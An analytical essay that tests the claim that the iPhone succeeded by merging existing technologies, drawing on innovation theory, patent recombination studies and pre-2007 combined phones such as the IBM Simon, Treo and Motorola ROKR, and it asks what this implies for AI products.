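# Whether combining existing technologies explains the iPhone's success, and what that implies for AI products

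## The argument about the iPhone and the ideas it depends on

The iPhone is the touchscreen smartphone that Apple, then a maker of computers and music players, announced on January 9, 2007 and planned to sell from that June. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, introduced it at the Macworld event in San Francisco. He told the audience that Apple had three new products: a widescreen version of its iPod music player, a mobile phone, and a device for email and the web. The crowd "muttered in confusion", according to ABC News' *The World Takes a Sip of Apple's Kool-Aid*. Jobs repeated the list until people understood that he was describing one device. In its press release, Apple (2007) also described the iPhone as "combining three products" in one small handheld device. Ten years later, the company had sold more than a billion iPhones, according to Apple's *iPhone at ten* (2017).

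Jobs also used the three-in-one idea to justify the price. In the transcript of the talk, *Macworld 2007*, he puts the most popular iPod at $199 and a typical smartphone at about $299 with a two-year contract. He says people bought both because phones played music so badly, and he rounds the total to $499. The iPhone would start at the same price.

But Jobs gave a second explanation in the same talk, and it doesn't fit well with the first. He said smartphones already combined a phone with email and a sort of "baby internet", but people found them hard to use because the plastic keys stayed the same for every application. Apple removed the keys and filled the front of the device with a screen that responds to fingers. By this account, Apple gave an existing combination a new interface in 2007. Both explanations come from the company selling the phone, so neither is evidence of why people later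 bought it.

### The argument in four premises

The first story has lasted, and people now use it to judge AI products. The journalist Brian Merchant called the iPhone a "container ship" of earlier inventions in his book *The One Device*, quoted in Begley's *The Inevitability of the iPhone* (2017). In *Mapping the rise of the iPhone*, the media scholar Ginette Verstraete similarly argues that, apart from the design and a better browser, Apple's innovation was to integrate old technologies and practices efficiently. The designer Gadi Amit, who worked on the Fitbit fitness tracker, draws a contrast with AI in Dezeen's 2025 article *Is this the twilight of the smartphone?* He argues that the smartphone built on the mobile phone, whereas a new AI device has no established AI assistant, with a culture behind it, to build on.

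Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. The parts of the iPhone already existed.
2. Each of its functions, meaning the jobs it did for its user, already had buyers.
3. Merging those functions and shrinking them into one pocketable object made the product succeed.
4. An AI product that merges no familiar functions therefore has weaker prospects.

Any one of the first three premises could be false while the others are true, and each needs its own kind of evidence. People often combine them in the remark that the iPhone was "just" a phone, an iPod and a browser in one device.

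Earlier products, patents and prototypes that contain the same parts can show that the iPhone's components were old, but not why people bought it. Whether a part counts as old also depends a lot on how specifically one describes it. Jobs said that Apple had invented multi-touch, the technique that lets a screen follow several fingers at once. Verstraete replies that multi-touch screens had been around for quite some time, though nobody had commercialised them on such a scale. Both can be right if Jobs meant a particular working screen and Verstraete means the general technique.

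The right evidence of demand is what people were already buying and using, and Jobs supplied some of it. According to *Macworld 2007*, about a billion mobile phones and 135 million MP3 players were sold worldwide in 2006, so two of the iPhone's three functions plainly had a mass market. Demand for the third, internet access, is less certain. Jobs could point to 209 million PCs sold that year and to Yahoo Mail's quarter of a billion users, which shows that people wanted email and the web at a desk. The idea that ordinary people also wanted them on a phone was an extrapolation, mostly from business users with BlackBerrys.

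The causal claim is hard to support. It requires evidence about devices that merged the same functions and failed, buyers' own reasons, and changes in sales when something other than the merging changed. Jobs showed the audience four phones that already joined calls to email and some form of web access (the Motorola Q, a BlackBerry, the Palm Treo and the Nokia E62), and he said they were no good. A defender of premise 3 can reasonably reply that these phones merged the functions badly and the iPhone merged them well. But if many devices merged the functions and only one did it well, then whatever made the iPhone's version better explains its success, and the defender has to say what that was.

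Premise 4 also doesn't follow from premise 3. Even if merging familiar functions made the iPhone succeed, products that merge none could still do well. Premise 4 needs evidence about how such products have fared.

One also needs a way to tell which products those are. The blog essay *Most AI products are making a familiar mistake* (2024) shows how slippery this is. Its advice agrees with premise 4: to reach a mass market, start from what masses of people already do and use AI to improve it. Yet the essay also describes the first chatbots and image generators as "smaller people", cheap and limited versions of illustrators, editors, writers and researchers. Those are all familiar functions that somebody already paid for. By that description a chatbot merges and shrinks more of them than the iPhone did, and premise 4 no longer applies to it. (The essay also reported that consumer adoption had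 flatlined. A year later Dezeen put weekly use of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, at 5 to 10 per cent of the world.)

Amit's version avoids this difficulty because its requirement is slightly different. He requires a new product to build on one established product, but doesn't specify how many functions it should combine.

### New combinations and new architectures

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter described innovation as recombination almost a century before the iPhone, in *The Theory Of Economic Development*. *Schumpeter's New Combinations* (Kurz, 2012) dates the German original to 1911. Schumpeter wrote that to produce is to combine materials and forces within our reach, and that producing something else means combining them differently. He defined economic development as the carrying out of "new combinations", of which he counted five kinds: a new good (or a new quality of an old one),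 a new method of production, a new market, a new source of supply, and a new organisation of an industry. He reserved the phrase for discontinuous changes, remarking that however many mail coaches you add, "you will never get a railway thereby".

This makes premise 1 much less significant. If all production combines what already exists, old parts don't distinguish the iPhone from any other product, successful or not. Patent records can test how far this pattern holds for inventions in general. Schumpeter also distinguished inventing a thing from carrying it into practice. He thought new possibilities are always abundant but have no economic importance until somebody acts on them. The fact that Apple didn't invent the touchscreen is relevant to who deserves credit for it, but has little bearing on why the phone sold.

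Schumpeter does not support premise 2. He held that producers usually start economic change and that consumers are "taught to want new things". If he was right, a lack of existing demand is fairly normal for an important new product, and it would be odd to treat it as a warning sign. But he offered this as a general observation, without counting cases, and he allowed that consumers sometimes start the change.

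Schumpeter's notion is very broad. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark supplied a narrower one in a study of why established companies stumble over apparently minor changes to their products. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, separate a product's components from its architecture. A component is a physically distinct part that embodies a core design concept and does a well-defined job. The architecture is the way the components link together. In an electric fan the components include the blade, the motor, the guard, the controls and the housing, and the choice of an electric motor as the source of power is a core design concept. An innovation can change the concepts, the links, both or neither:

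| Kind of innovation | Core design concepts | Links between components | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | Kept | Kept | A ceiling fan with a better blade or a stronger motor |
| Modular | Changed | Kept | A telephone with a digital dialling device in place of an analogue one |
| Architectural | Kept | Changed | A portable fan |
| Radical | Changed | Changed | Central air conditioning |

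A company that makes large ceiling fans already knows about blades, motors and controls. But in a portable fan, the motor sits in the room beside the blade, so motor size, blade dimensions and airflow affect one another in new ways, and in a smaller machine the weight of the housing starts to affect the blade's performance. The company's knowledge of each part still applies, but its knowledge of how to fit them together may now mislead it. Henderson and Clark also give a real case. In the mid-1950s, engineers at RCA, the American electronics company, built a prototype portable transistor radio from technology RCA had mastered, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony entered the American market with such a radio, and for years it made its radios under licence from RCA.

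So a product can be a major innovation even if all its parts are old. The iPhone seems at least partly an architectural innovation. A management scholar writing in The Conversation notes that its on-screen keyboard used software on a general-purpose screen to do what had required dedicated hardware. It is debatable whether the screen itself also embodied a new core concept, but the scheme doesn't require a definite answer, because Henderson and Clark treat the four kinds of innovation as matters of degree.

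However, this idea can't by itself support premise 3, because it explains which companies struggle with a change and has little to do with buyers. A portable fan also doesn't merge functions, since it moves air, as the ceiling fan did. The claim that "integration" made the iPhone succeed might mean that the phone put several functions in one device or that its parts worked together in a new way, and only the first meaning leads to premise 4.

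### What a door handle tells you and an empty text box does not

The second part of the argument about AI products is a concern that many of them don't show newcomers what they are for. Designers discuss this problem using two terms, which they often confuse.

An affordance is an action that an object makes possible for a particular user. The psychologist J. J. Gibson coined the word to describe a relationship between the two. For example, the same chair affords lifting to a strong adult but not to a small child. Gibson's affordances didn't have to be perceivable or even known to anyone (Norman, 2008). Donald Norman, who brought the word into design, later decided that designers needed another word for what they actually do. He chose "signifier", meaning any perceivable sign of which action is possible and where.

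A door handle usually affords pulling, because a hand can grip it, and its shape is also a sign to pull for anyone who has used a handle before. But the sign can suggest the wrong action. Norman (2013), in *The Psychopathology of Everyday Things*, describes the toilet door on an Amtrak train, whose handle misled people because it looked like something to pull. The passenger had to rotate it and slide the door to the right.

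The blinking cursor in an AI system's empty text box is a signifier for typing. But nothing in the box indicates whether the system can draft a letter, explain a rash or fix a spreadsheet, or how well it would do so. Such a product has unclear affordances, meaning that a new user can't tell its possible uses by looking at it or trying it briefly. Strictly speaking, it has many affordances but lacks the signifiers to show them.

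This suggests a different reason from premise 3 for why familiar functions might matter. The iPhone's glass can be touched anywhere, but nothing about the glass itself shows what a touch will do. Apple filled it with icons for functions buyers already knew, such as the phone, mail, photos and the iPod. A product made of familiar functions needs almost no new signifiers, because the names and pictures already exist. If that is the mechanism, an AI product could get the same benefit from examples or suggested tasks, without merging existing functions.

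Other people can also supply the missing signs. We learn what to do by watching them or from the trails they leave, such as a path worn across a field. Norman calls these signs social signifiers. A text box without instructions may still be clear enough to someone who has seen a colleague use it.

### Rogers's five attributes

There is a separate body of research on diffusion, the spread of a product through a population over time. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962, the sociologist Everett Rogers named five attributes that affect how fast a product spreads. All five depend on how potential users perceive the product.

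- **Relative advantage:** how much better it seems than what they use now.
- **Compatibility:** how well it fits their habits, values and past experience.
- **Complexity:** how hard it seems to understand and use (more of this slows diffusion).
- **Trialability:** how easily they can try it before committing themselves.
- **Observability:** how easily other people can see the results.

Merging familiar functions mostly helps with compatibility. Jobs was counting on this when he said that tens of millions of iPod owners already knew how to sync a device with a computer, and that the iPhone would work the same way. But merging also tends to add complexity. Norman writes that many products defy understanding simply because they have too many functions and controls, and Jobs said much the same about smartphones, which he described as smarter than ordinary phones but harder to use. Each added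 function makes it harder to design a simple interface. The iPhone may well have succeeded despite how much it merged, because its interface limited the added complexity.

Trialability and observability have little to do with merging existing technologies. A free web page takes a minute to try, while a $499 phone is expensive to try outside a shop. A product could do badly on compatibility and still spread quickly because it is free to try. An argument based only on how many familiar functions a product contains would leave this out.

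### One product, chosen because it succeeded

The iPhone is an awkward test of these ideas, partly because it is a single product that differed from its rivals in many ways at once. Begley credits Jobs's insistence on intuitive design, and also timing. The scholar in The Conversation considers the phone technically unremarkable and credits the decision to build a handheld computer that could also make calls. Verstraete adds Apple's deal with the carriers, the companies that run the phone networks, because it gave Apple the control they had largely held over what phones could do. All of these explanations fit the sales of one phone, and so does premise 3, so we can't choose among them from the iPhone's success alone.

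The iPhone also changed after its launch. Apple opened the App Store, its shop for other companies' software, a year later, in 2008. The billion sales by 2017 therefore belong to a series of devices, most of which did far more than play music, make calls and load web pages. Jobs's target in *Macworld 2007*, 1 per cent of the phone market or 10 million units in 2008, is a better yardstick for the original three-in-one device.

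The worse problem is that people study the iPhone because it succeeded. Any feature of a successful product looks like a cause of its success until someone checks how often failed products had it too, and failed products have also combined existing technologies. IBM unveiled a smartphone called the Simon in 1992, fifteen years before the iPhone, and it failed. Begley attributes this to bulky hardware and the near absence of wi-fi. She may well be right, but her explanation is about timing, and it implies that the same idea of a combined device can fail in one decade and succeed in another.

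The Simon doesn't refute the weaker form of premise 3. Merging could have been one of several necessary ingredients, present in every success but also in some failures. To find out, we would need to start with all the devices that merged these functions, including those that failed, and count how many spread. A forecaster who starts with the iPhone has a reference class (the past cases treated as similar to the current one) with only one member, and chose it already knowing that it had succeeded.

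## Evidence from patents on how often inventions combine existing parts

A forecaster can get a much larger reference class by looking at inventions in general. Patent records are useful for this because they include inventions that nobody ever bought. They show how often new inventions consist of existing parts, as the iPhone did according to premise 1, but they can't explain why the iPhone sold.

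### How patent codes stand for components

The US Patent Office labels every patent with at least one technology code, which consists of a broad class and a narrower subclass. Code 505/160, for example, covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring or testing. If the new part of an invention draws on several technologies, the examiner can assign several codes. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues treated these codes as components and studied how patents granted between 1790 and 2010 used them. The office had about 161,000 codes at the time of the study.

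Of the patents studied, 77% have two or more classification codes. The share with only one code fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12% in recent years.

A patent with two codes may repeat an earlier combination, so Youn and colleagues counted new combinations separately. For example, if two patents each have the codes A and B, and a third has C, D and E, the three patents use five codes but only two distinct combinations. In the patent records, every 100 additional patents added about 60 new combinations, and this ratio held for almost two centuries. The other 40 or so reused an earlier combination, which patent law allows when an invention improves on an earlier one.

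Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations of codes all grew exponentially. The growth of codes then slowed sharply, while combinations kept pace with patents. The researchers conclude that inventors now work almost entirely by combining existing technologies.

The records probably exaggerate this slowdown. When the patent office creates a code, it also assigns the code to every older patent that used the same technology, so a technology that examiners first recognised in 1990 can be dated to 1880 in the data. But the codes understate how much inventors rely on old parts, because they cover only the technologies that matter to an invention's novelty. A patent on a new light bulb filament might have a single code, even though the bulb also needs ordinary glass and wiring.

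Many of these combinations also join fairly closely related technologies. In about half of recent patents with several codes, all the codes come from one class, up from about 30% in the decades after the Second World War. Even in the patent on recombinant DNA, the technique for joining genes from different organisms, 20 of the 24 codes come from one class. The iPhone combined a phone, a music player and a web browser, which are less closely related, so the patent evidence supports the general idea of recombination better than it supports combinations as wide as the iPhone's.

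### Why good combinations are scarce

Combinations are so common partly because so many are possible. Ten components give 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2). Each component can be either in or out of a combination, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets. Excluding the empty set and the ten sets with a single component leaves 1,013 combinations of two or more. Twenty components give 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. The Patent Office's 161,000 codes allow about 13 billion pairs.

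In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) models economic growth as a process in which people make new ideas by combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. Each useful result can be combined again, so potential ideas soon become far more numerous than anyone can test. Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited mostly by our ability to turn potential ideas into usable form, and much less by our ability to think of them.

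Other economists have extended the model. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, made the amount of research a decision within it. Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, argues that growth can continue even if exceptionally good ideas are very rare, because the number of combinations grows so fast that people can keep finding better ones.

These are models, and the raw count of possible combinations overstates the choice inventors have. Many combinations are useless, like the espresso-making toothbrush that Youn and colleagues give as an example, and nobody would try most of them. Youn and colleagues also found that inventors reuse some combinations far more often than a random search would, so inventors must have some idea where to look.

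Still, Weitzman's point fits the iPhone quite well, as does Schumpeter's similar remark about abundant possibilities. Other companies had already thought of combining phones with other devices, so the scarce thing was the ability to pick a good version and develop it until it worked.

### When finished technologies become parts

The components in these counts can themselves be combinations of parts. The iPhone's makers could treat a whole music player as one component instead of starting from raw silicon and glass. Fink and Teimouri (2019), in *The mathematical structure of innovation*, model this process, which they call technological recursion. Once a combination works reliably, people name it and use it as a single component. GPS consists of atomic clocks, satellites and receivers, and an atomic clock consists of lasers, microwave cavities and vacuum chambers. Without these intermediate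 units, GPS would need at least 13 components instead of three. GPS then became a component of guided missiles and earthquake monitors.

Turning a combination into a component means later technologies need fewer separate pieces, but it also adds one more component to search through. Fink and Teimouri illustrate this with children who each scoop a fixed number of Lego pieces out of a box. A child who has glued wheels to axles can make more toys than a child with only loose bricks. But a child who also glues together pieces that seldom belong together makes the fewest, because she keeps drawing glued pieces for toys she can't finish.

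They work through a small example with the letters a, b, c and d, which can spell ten English words if letters may repeat. Only one of those words needs a single letter, so one letter drawn at random spells 0.25 words on average. If "ad" is added as a fifth component, four of the ten words need only one component, and a single draw spells 0.8 words on average, 3.2 times as many. With three or more draws, however, adding "ad" reduces the expected number of words.

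Fink and Teimouri then applied the same test to all English words, a large set of recipes, and known therapies that combine several drugs. They looked for combinations that increase the number of things one can make when turned into components:

| Domain | Things to make | Basic components | Combinations of up to five components | Combinations that help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 38,970 | 26 letters | 128,413 | 4,426 (3.4%) |
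| Recipes | 56,498 | 381 ingredients | 65,157,341 | 9,839 (0.015%) |
| Drug therapies | 1,363 | 901 drugs | 3,130 | 1,381 (44%) |

They describe the helpful combinations as rare, which is true of words and recipes but hardly of drugs. They also found that between 97% and 99% of the helpful combinations were complete technologies, meaning whole words, recipes or therapies. They take this as strong evidence that people build new technologies out of complete ones.

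However, the method partly guarantees this result. In the four-letter example, the three extra words that a single draw can produce are spelled with only a and d, such as "dad". Adding a word as a component mainly makes that same word easier to produce, and a fragment that isn't a word can't get this advantage. The model is a clear account of how finished technologies can speed up later invention, but the 97% to 99% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It also counts how many things people can make without measuring how much anyone wants them.

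### What separates valuable combinations from the rest

To compare good combinations with bad ones across millions of patents, researchers usually measure a patent's value by counting its citations, meaning the later patents that list it as relevant earlier work. Citation counts are noisy, but they correlate with experts' estimates of a patent's financial value and with the stock market value of the company that owns it.

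Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, used patent citations to study unfamiliar combinations. He measured familiarity by how often and how recently earlier inventors had used the same patent subclasses, counting a use five years earlier about 37% as much as a current one. Inventions that experimented with new components and combinations were less useful on average, but new combinations had more variable results, with more failures and more breakthroughs.

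Fleming expected familiar components to make results more predictable, but heavy reuse of components eventually made results more variable. AcaWiki's summary of his paper, *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, suggests that the most effective inventions may be very new combinations of familiar components.

Later evidence fits that suggestion better than it fits a general warning against new combinations. In *Technology familiarity, recombinant novelty, and breakthrough invention*, Arts and Veugelers (2015) studied 26 years of US biotechnology patents and found that joining familiar components for the first time raised average usefulness, made breakthroughs more likely and made failures less likely. This contradicts Fleming's result on averages, at least for biotechnology. New combinations may be risky mainly when the components are also unfamiliar.

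In these studies, a "familiar" component is one that inventors had often used. Buyers may never have heard of it, so the findings do not support building products from functions that buyers already know.

Kaplan and Vakili (2015), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation*, argue that citations reflect both the novelty of an idea and its economic value. They studied 2,826 US patents on fullerenes and carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cages and tubes of carbon atoms. To measure novelty separately, they used a program to group words that tend to appear together in the patents' abstracts into topics. They set the number of topics at 100 and counted a patent as opening a topic if the topic made up at least 20% of its abstract and the inventor applied within a year of the topic's first appearance. They chose the 20% threshold because it best matched the judgement of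 three nanotechnology experts. They found 189 topic-opening patents.

They then measured how widely each patent's inventors had searched, using two scores from 0 to 1 based on the classes of the earlier patents it cited. Distance is higher when those classes are far apart in the Patent Office's classification system, and diversity is higher when the citations are spread over many classes. If wide recombination produces new ideas, patents that opened new topics should score higher on both.

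Patents that opened a new topic averaged 0.68 for diversity and 0.37 for distance, compared with 0.74 and 0.41 for other patents. The differences are small, but both measures remained negatively associated with opening a topic after Kaplan and Vakili controlled for the inventors' experience, the number of earlier patents cited, and other factors. The new ideas tended to come from people searching deeply in a narrow area.

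With other characteristics held at their averages, a patent that opened a topic had a 7.2% chance of being among the 5% most cited, compared with 2.4% for other patents. Wide recombination had a direct positive association with citation counts, though this was statistically clear only for distance. It also made a patent less likely to open a topic. These direct and indirect effects roughly cancelled out, leaving a total effect on citations that was indistinguishable from zero.

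This finding counts against the view that breakthroughs usually come from combining a wide range of technologies, though it covers only carbon nanotubes, which are not an obvious guide to consumer electronics. Only 20 of the 189 patents that opened new topics were also among the most cited, so the novel patents were usually not the most valuable ones by that measure.

Recent work on drugs avoids some of the trouble with patent codes, because a drug's components are visible in its molecule. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, broke 13,786 anti-allergy drugs into standard clusters of atoms that largely determine how a drug behaves. He called a drug novel if it contained a cluster no earlier drug in the data had, a recombination if it used known clusters the company hadn't previously put together in one drug, and a refinement if it reused a set the company had already used.

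Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of new drugs were recombinations and 13% were novel. The recombination share is 65% if a combination has to be new to the whole market and not just to the company. The novel share fell from 20% to 8% over the period, which resembles the slowdown in new patent codes.

But the common kind of invention wasn't the most valuable. Teng estimated the value of each drug's patents from how the stock market reacted to them. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, patents on novel drugs were worth 183% more than patents on refinements. Patents on recombinations were worth 95% more than refinements if they used another company's clusters and 73% more if they used only the company's own. Among drugs that never reached trials, he found no clear differences. The estimates are imprecise, so the exact gap between novel drugs and recombinations is uncertain. Even so, they suggest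 revising the older picture to say that combining known parts is worth more than repeating a known combination, but finding a new part may be worth more than either.

### What old parts tell a forecaster

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new products succeed, and that 90% of the successes and 88% of the failures combine existing parts. These numbers are invented, but they show how little we might learn from premise 1 even if it is true. A product picked at random from the 1,000 has a 10% chance of success. The products that combine existing parts include 90 successes and 792 failures, so learning that a product is one of them raises its chance to 90 out of 882, or 10.2%.

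The ratio between the two percentages, known as the likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds of success. Here it is 90 ÷ 88, or about 1.02. A feature that fewer successes have can be much more informative if it is also much rarer among failures. For example, a feature found in 60% of successes and 15% of failures would have a ratio of 4, and would raise the chance of success from 10% to about 31%.

Youn and colleagues didn't separate successful inventions from unsuccessful ones, so this ratio can't be calculated from their 77% figure. Kaplan and Vakili's data on nanotube patents come closer to what is needed. The most cited 5% of their patents had an average diversity of 0.76, and the rest had 0.74, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference in distance was clearer (0.47 against 0.40) but still small compared with the variation among patents. Knowing how widely a nanotube patent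 combined earlier work would therefore barely help predict whether it became a breakthrough.

Likewise, the fact that an AI product only combines existing technologies is a weak argument for or against its success. A forecaster needs to know which kinds of combinations do well. The patent studies suggest some factors that may matter, such as how familiar the components are and how deeply the inventors know the field.

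But those candidates concern invention, not sales. Citations record what later inventors and examiners found relevant. Even Teng's stock market measure records what investors expected before most of the drugs had reached a patient, if they ever did. Patents are also the wrong unit for judging the iPhone, because each is supposed to cover a single invention. A company can patent the components of a jet engine but not the engine as a whole, and no patent covers the whole iPhone. A patented invention that combines two technologies may still do only one job for the user.

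In *Small but not least changes*, He and Lee (2024) tried to get closer to the market by studying products directly, comparing the features of 4,496 car models sold in the United States from model years 2013 to 2024. They called a car disruptive if later cars resembled it without resembling its predecessors. Disruptive cars often differed only slightly from their predecessors. For example, a Tesla scored higher than Chevrolet's electric cars even though it departed less from earlier cars. But the disruption score depends on resemblance between cars, so a model that other manufacturers copied could score well even if few people bought it.

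## Phones that combined several devices before the iPhone

Phones that companies sold are a more direct test of premise 3 than patents are, because buyers could accept or reject them. Several companies combined the phone with other devices before 2007, and their results ranged from 50,000 sales to tens of millions of subscribers.

### The IBM Simon

Frank Canova, an engineer at IBM's laboratory in Boca Raton, Florida, had the idea for the Simon in 1992 while experimenting with touch-sensitive glass for computer monitors. According to *From the Simon to the BlackBerry* (Woyke, 2014), his team had 14 weeks to build a working prototype for Comdex, a large computer trade show in Las Vegas. The prototype drew crowds, and BellSouth, a phone company based in Atlanta, agreed to sell a finished version, which went on sale on August 16, 1994.

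*Before IPhone and Android Came Simon, the First Smartphone* (Sager, 2012) describes IBM's Simon as a cell phone, pager, fax machine and computer in one case. The computer handled email and included a calendar, an address book, a calculator, a world clock, a notepad and a puzzle game. The pager needed a separate card that went into a slot in the phone. IBM had imagined cards that would add a camera, maps or music, but owners mostly used the slot for the pager or more memory.

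Much of the Simon's interface would look familiar to an iPhone owner. The user dialled on a picture of a keypad and opened the other functions by touching icons, using a finger or a stylus on a monochrome touchscreen of about 4.5 by 1.5 inches. IBM had therefore already replaced fixed keys with software controls, which was Jobs's second explanation for the iPhone. The Simon still failed, but its controls worked badly. The journalist Harry McCracken, who reviewed the phone in 1994, recalls in Fast Company's *How IBM invented the smartphone, then abandoned it* that he had to turn it sideways to type on the full keyboard and sometimes waited ten seconds for it to respond. The phone had a 16 MHz processor, 1 MB of memory and 1 MB of storage, according to Computerworld's *The smartphone is 20 years old, believe it or not*.

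The phone measured 8 by 2.5 by 1.5 inches and weighed 18 ounces. According to Woyke, the battery lasted for one hour of talking or eight hours of standby, but Sager says it could last as little as 30 minutes where coverage was poor. Gary Wisgo, who managed the project, told Woyke that the engineers could have fitted a huge battery, but nobody would have bought the phone, which was "too big already".

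Sending data was awkward too. BellSouth's network carried analogue voice calls, so the Simon used a built-in modem to dial a remote computer, usually an office email server, according to Canova's own archive, *Simon History*. The 1992 prototype had shown maps, weather, news and share prices, but IBM left these out of the finished phone because no commercial internet service could supply the data. Outside companies wrote only one program for the Simon. According to Computerworld, it cost $3,000 for the PC software plus $300 for each phone.

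BellSouth charged $899 with a two-year contract and sold the phone across its 15-state network. It later cut the price to $599, and it dropped the Simon in February 1995, after selling about 50,000 in six months. (Lexikon Services' *Simon Cellular Phone/PDA (Personal Digital Assistant)* claims that IBM made only about 2,000, but Canova's archive and most other accounts give the higher figure.)

Selling 50,000 Simons was a better result than it sounds. BellSouth had about 1.7 million mobile customers in late 1993, according to Pen-Based Computing's *Mobile Computing Products Abound At Fall COMDEX* (1993), so it sold roughly one Simon for every 34 of them. Pen-Based Computing's *1993 Market for Smart Handheld Devices up 30%* reported that makers shipped 160,000 handheld organisers, which couldn't make calls, in the last five months of 1993. McCracken doesn't consider the Simon an abject failure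 either.

Some owners had good reasons to like the Simon. According to the Irish Times' *$900 and a battery life of one hour* (2014), London's Science Museum bought its Simon from a project manager at a construction firm. He told the curator Charlotte Connelly that when he was away on a job, his co-workers could fax him technical drawings and he could sign them and send them back. But few people needed to handle documents this way.

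Connelly (2014) attributes the Simon's withdrawal to its price, its battery and the lack of mobile internet. Sager adds that people were then excited by small flip phones costing about $500, and that IBM was in crisis, having lost $16 billion and more than 100,000 jobs between 1991 and 1993. IBM moved the Simon work from Florida to North Carolina, many of the engineers left, and the company abandoned a smaller successor called Neon. The battery and price help explain why few people bought a Simon, but IBM's finances mainly explain why it never released a second version.

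### The Treo, the N-Gage, the ROKR and the Prada

The Treo was one of the phones Jobs dismissed on stage in 2007. Handspring, a maker of handheld organisers, launched it in 2002, and Palm bought the company the next year. Palm's *Form 10-K* (2006), an annual report for investors, describes the Treo as combining a phone with email, web browsing, multimedia and office software, for people who would otherwise carry several devices. These features cover all three functions Jobs later listed for the iPhone.

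The Treo also sold well by Palm's standards. Palm shipped 2.3 million Treos in the year to June 2006, according to TWICE. It sold a record 750,000 smartphones in the quarter that ended four weeks before the iPhone went on sale, up 43% from a year earlier, according to PalmInfocenter's *Palm Reports Q4 and FY 2007 Results*. But Jobs put worldwide phone sales at about a billion in 2006, so Palm's 2.3 million Treos were about 0.2% of the market.

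The handset's price can't explain this, because in November 2006 the American carrier Cingular was selling the Treo 680 for $200, well below the iPhone's $499. Fortt (2006), in *The trouble with Palm and its Treo*, points instead to an ageing operating system and to the carriers, which largely controlled when, where and for how much Palm could sell its phones. He also thought monthly charges had put off some professionals.

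Nokia's N-Gage (2003) combined a phone with a handheld games console and cost $299. According to Google Arts & Culture, gamers were already carrying both devices, so premise 2 held here too. Nokia hoped to sell six to nine million by the end of 2004. Two weeks after the launch it announced sales of 400,000, but a research firm counted only about 5,000 sold in American shops in the first week. The Register's *Nokia figures claim massive N-Gage sales* (2003) suggested that Nokia was counting phones shipped to shops rather than sold to customers. Estimates of total sales range from two million, in FierceWireless' *Nokia N-Gage R.I.P*, to about three million, in a 2023 Time Extension retrospective.

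The Nokia N-Gage was poorly designed. Owners had to switch off the phone and take out the battery to change games. They also had to hold it sideways against the head to make a call, which people mocked as "side-talking". Stuff's *Nokia N-Gage at 20* also lists stiff buttons, slow loading and a battery that a few hours of play could drain, leaving the owner without a phone.

The Motorola ROKR is perhaps the most useful comparison, because Apple helped make it. It combined a phone and camera with iTunes, Apple's music software, and went on sale in September 2005 for $249.99 with a two-year Cingular contract. In Apple's (2005) launch announcement, Jobs promised "the world's best music experience on a mobile phone", but the phone held at most 100 songs.

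Motorola sold 250,000 ROKR phones in about three weeks. Albert Lin, an analyst at American Technology Research, estimated that the company had expected to sell only 150,000 to 200,000 in that time. But *iTunes phone sales ok, but it's no nano* (Cantrell, 2005) reported that Lin also found customers were returning the phone at three to six times the normal rate, which he put in the low single digits. If the normal rate was 3%, between 9% and 18% of buyers returned their ROKR. BetaNews' *Motorola iTunes Phone Not Selling Well* (2005) reported that Motorola's ordinary RAZR phone sold about 500,000 a week, compared with 83,000 for the ROKR. Cingular later cut the ROKR's price to $149.99. Ed Zander, Motorola's chief executive, thought the advertising had misled people, who "were looking for an iPod, and that's not what it is."

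The LG Prada, which LG designed with the Italian fashion house, looked the most like an iPhone. It reached European shops in early 2007 at a price of €600, months before the iPhone went on sale anywhere. Mobile Phone Museum's *LG* calls it the first phone to ship with a capacitive touchscreen, which detects a finger electrically, without pressure or a stylus. It also had a camera, a music player and a web browser. LG sold more than a million in 18 months, according to Telecompaper's *LG Electronics launches second Prada phone*. LG (2011) called this "an unqualified success", and it may have been one for an expensive fashion phone, but Apple sold 3.7 million iPhones in about six months, by the end of 2007.

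### A combination that spread in Japan

In February 1999, the Japanese carrier NTT DoCoMo launched i-mode, a service that put messages, pictures, games and online information on its customers' phones. Within two years it had 18 million subscribers, or 45% of DoCoMo's voice customers in Japan, according to Whang's *i-Mode* (2002). Knowledge at Wharton later put the number at 34 million. These figures don't show how often subscribers used the service, but demand was strong enough that DoCoMo sometimes had to limit new sign-ups, according to Eurotechnology's *The mobile internet was born 16 years ago in Japan*.

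Before the iPhone, millions of Japanese customers had subscribed to a version of the internet on their phones. This supplies the evidence missing from premise 2 that ordinary people wanted it.

People disagree about why i-mode spread. The History of the Web points out that the web was slow to arrive in Japan, so much of the population first went online by phone. By that account, i-mode faced weak competition from the PC. Frank Rose's *Pocket Monster* rejects the idea that Japan was a peculiar market and credits how DoCoMo set up and sold the service. Both explanations could be true. DoCoMo didn't repeat the success abroad, which fits the first explanation but could also reflect poorer choices in other countries.

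i-mode also complicates a popular complaint about carriers. Curwen (2007), in *iPhone but the jury is out*, reports the argument that American phones remained hard to use because carriers bought most of them and dictated their specifications. But a carrier created i-mode. Carrier control may have hurt the Treo, but it doesn't always prevent a good product.

### What went wrong in each case

| Product | Functions joined | Price | Sales | Outcome |
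|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Simon (1994) | Phone, fax, email, organiser, optional pager | $899 with contract | About 50,000 in six months | BellSouth dropped it in 1995 |
| i-mode (1999) | Phone, messages, online services, games | Carrier subscription | 18 million subscribers within two years | Spread widely in Japan |
| Treo (2002) | Phone, email, web, organiser, multimedia | $200 with contract (680 model, 2006) | 2.3 million in the year to June 2006 | Still growing in mid-2007 |
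| N-Gage (2003) | Phone, games console, internet | $299 | 2 to 3 million in total | Nokia retreated from it in 2005 |
| ROKR (2005) | Phone, music player, camera | $249.99 with contract | 250,000 in about three weeks | High returns and a price cut |
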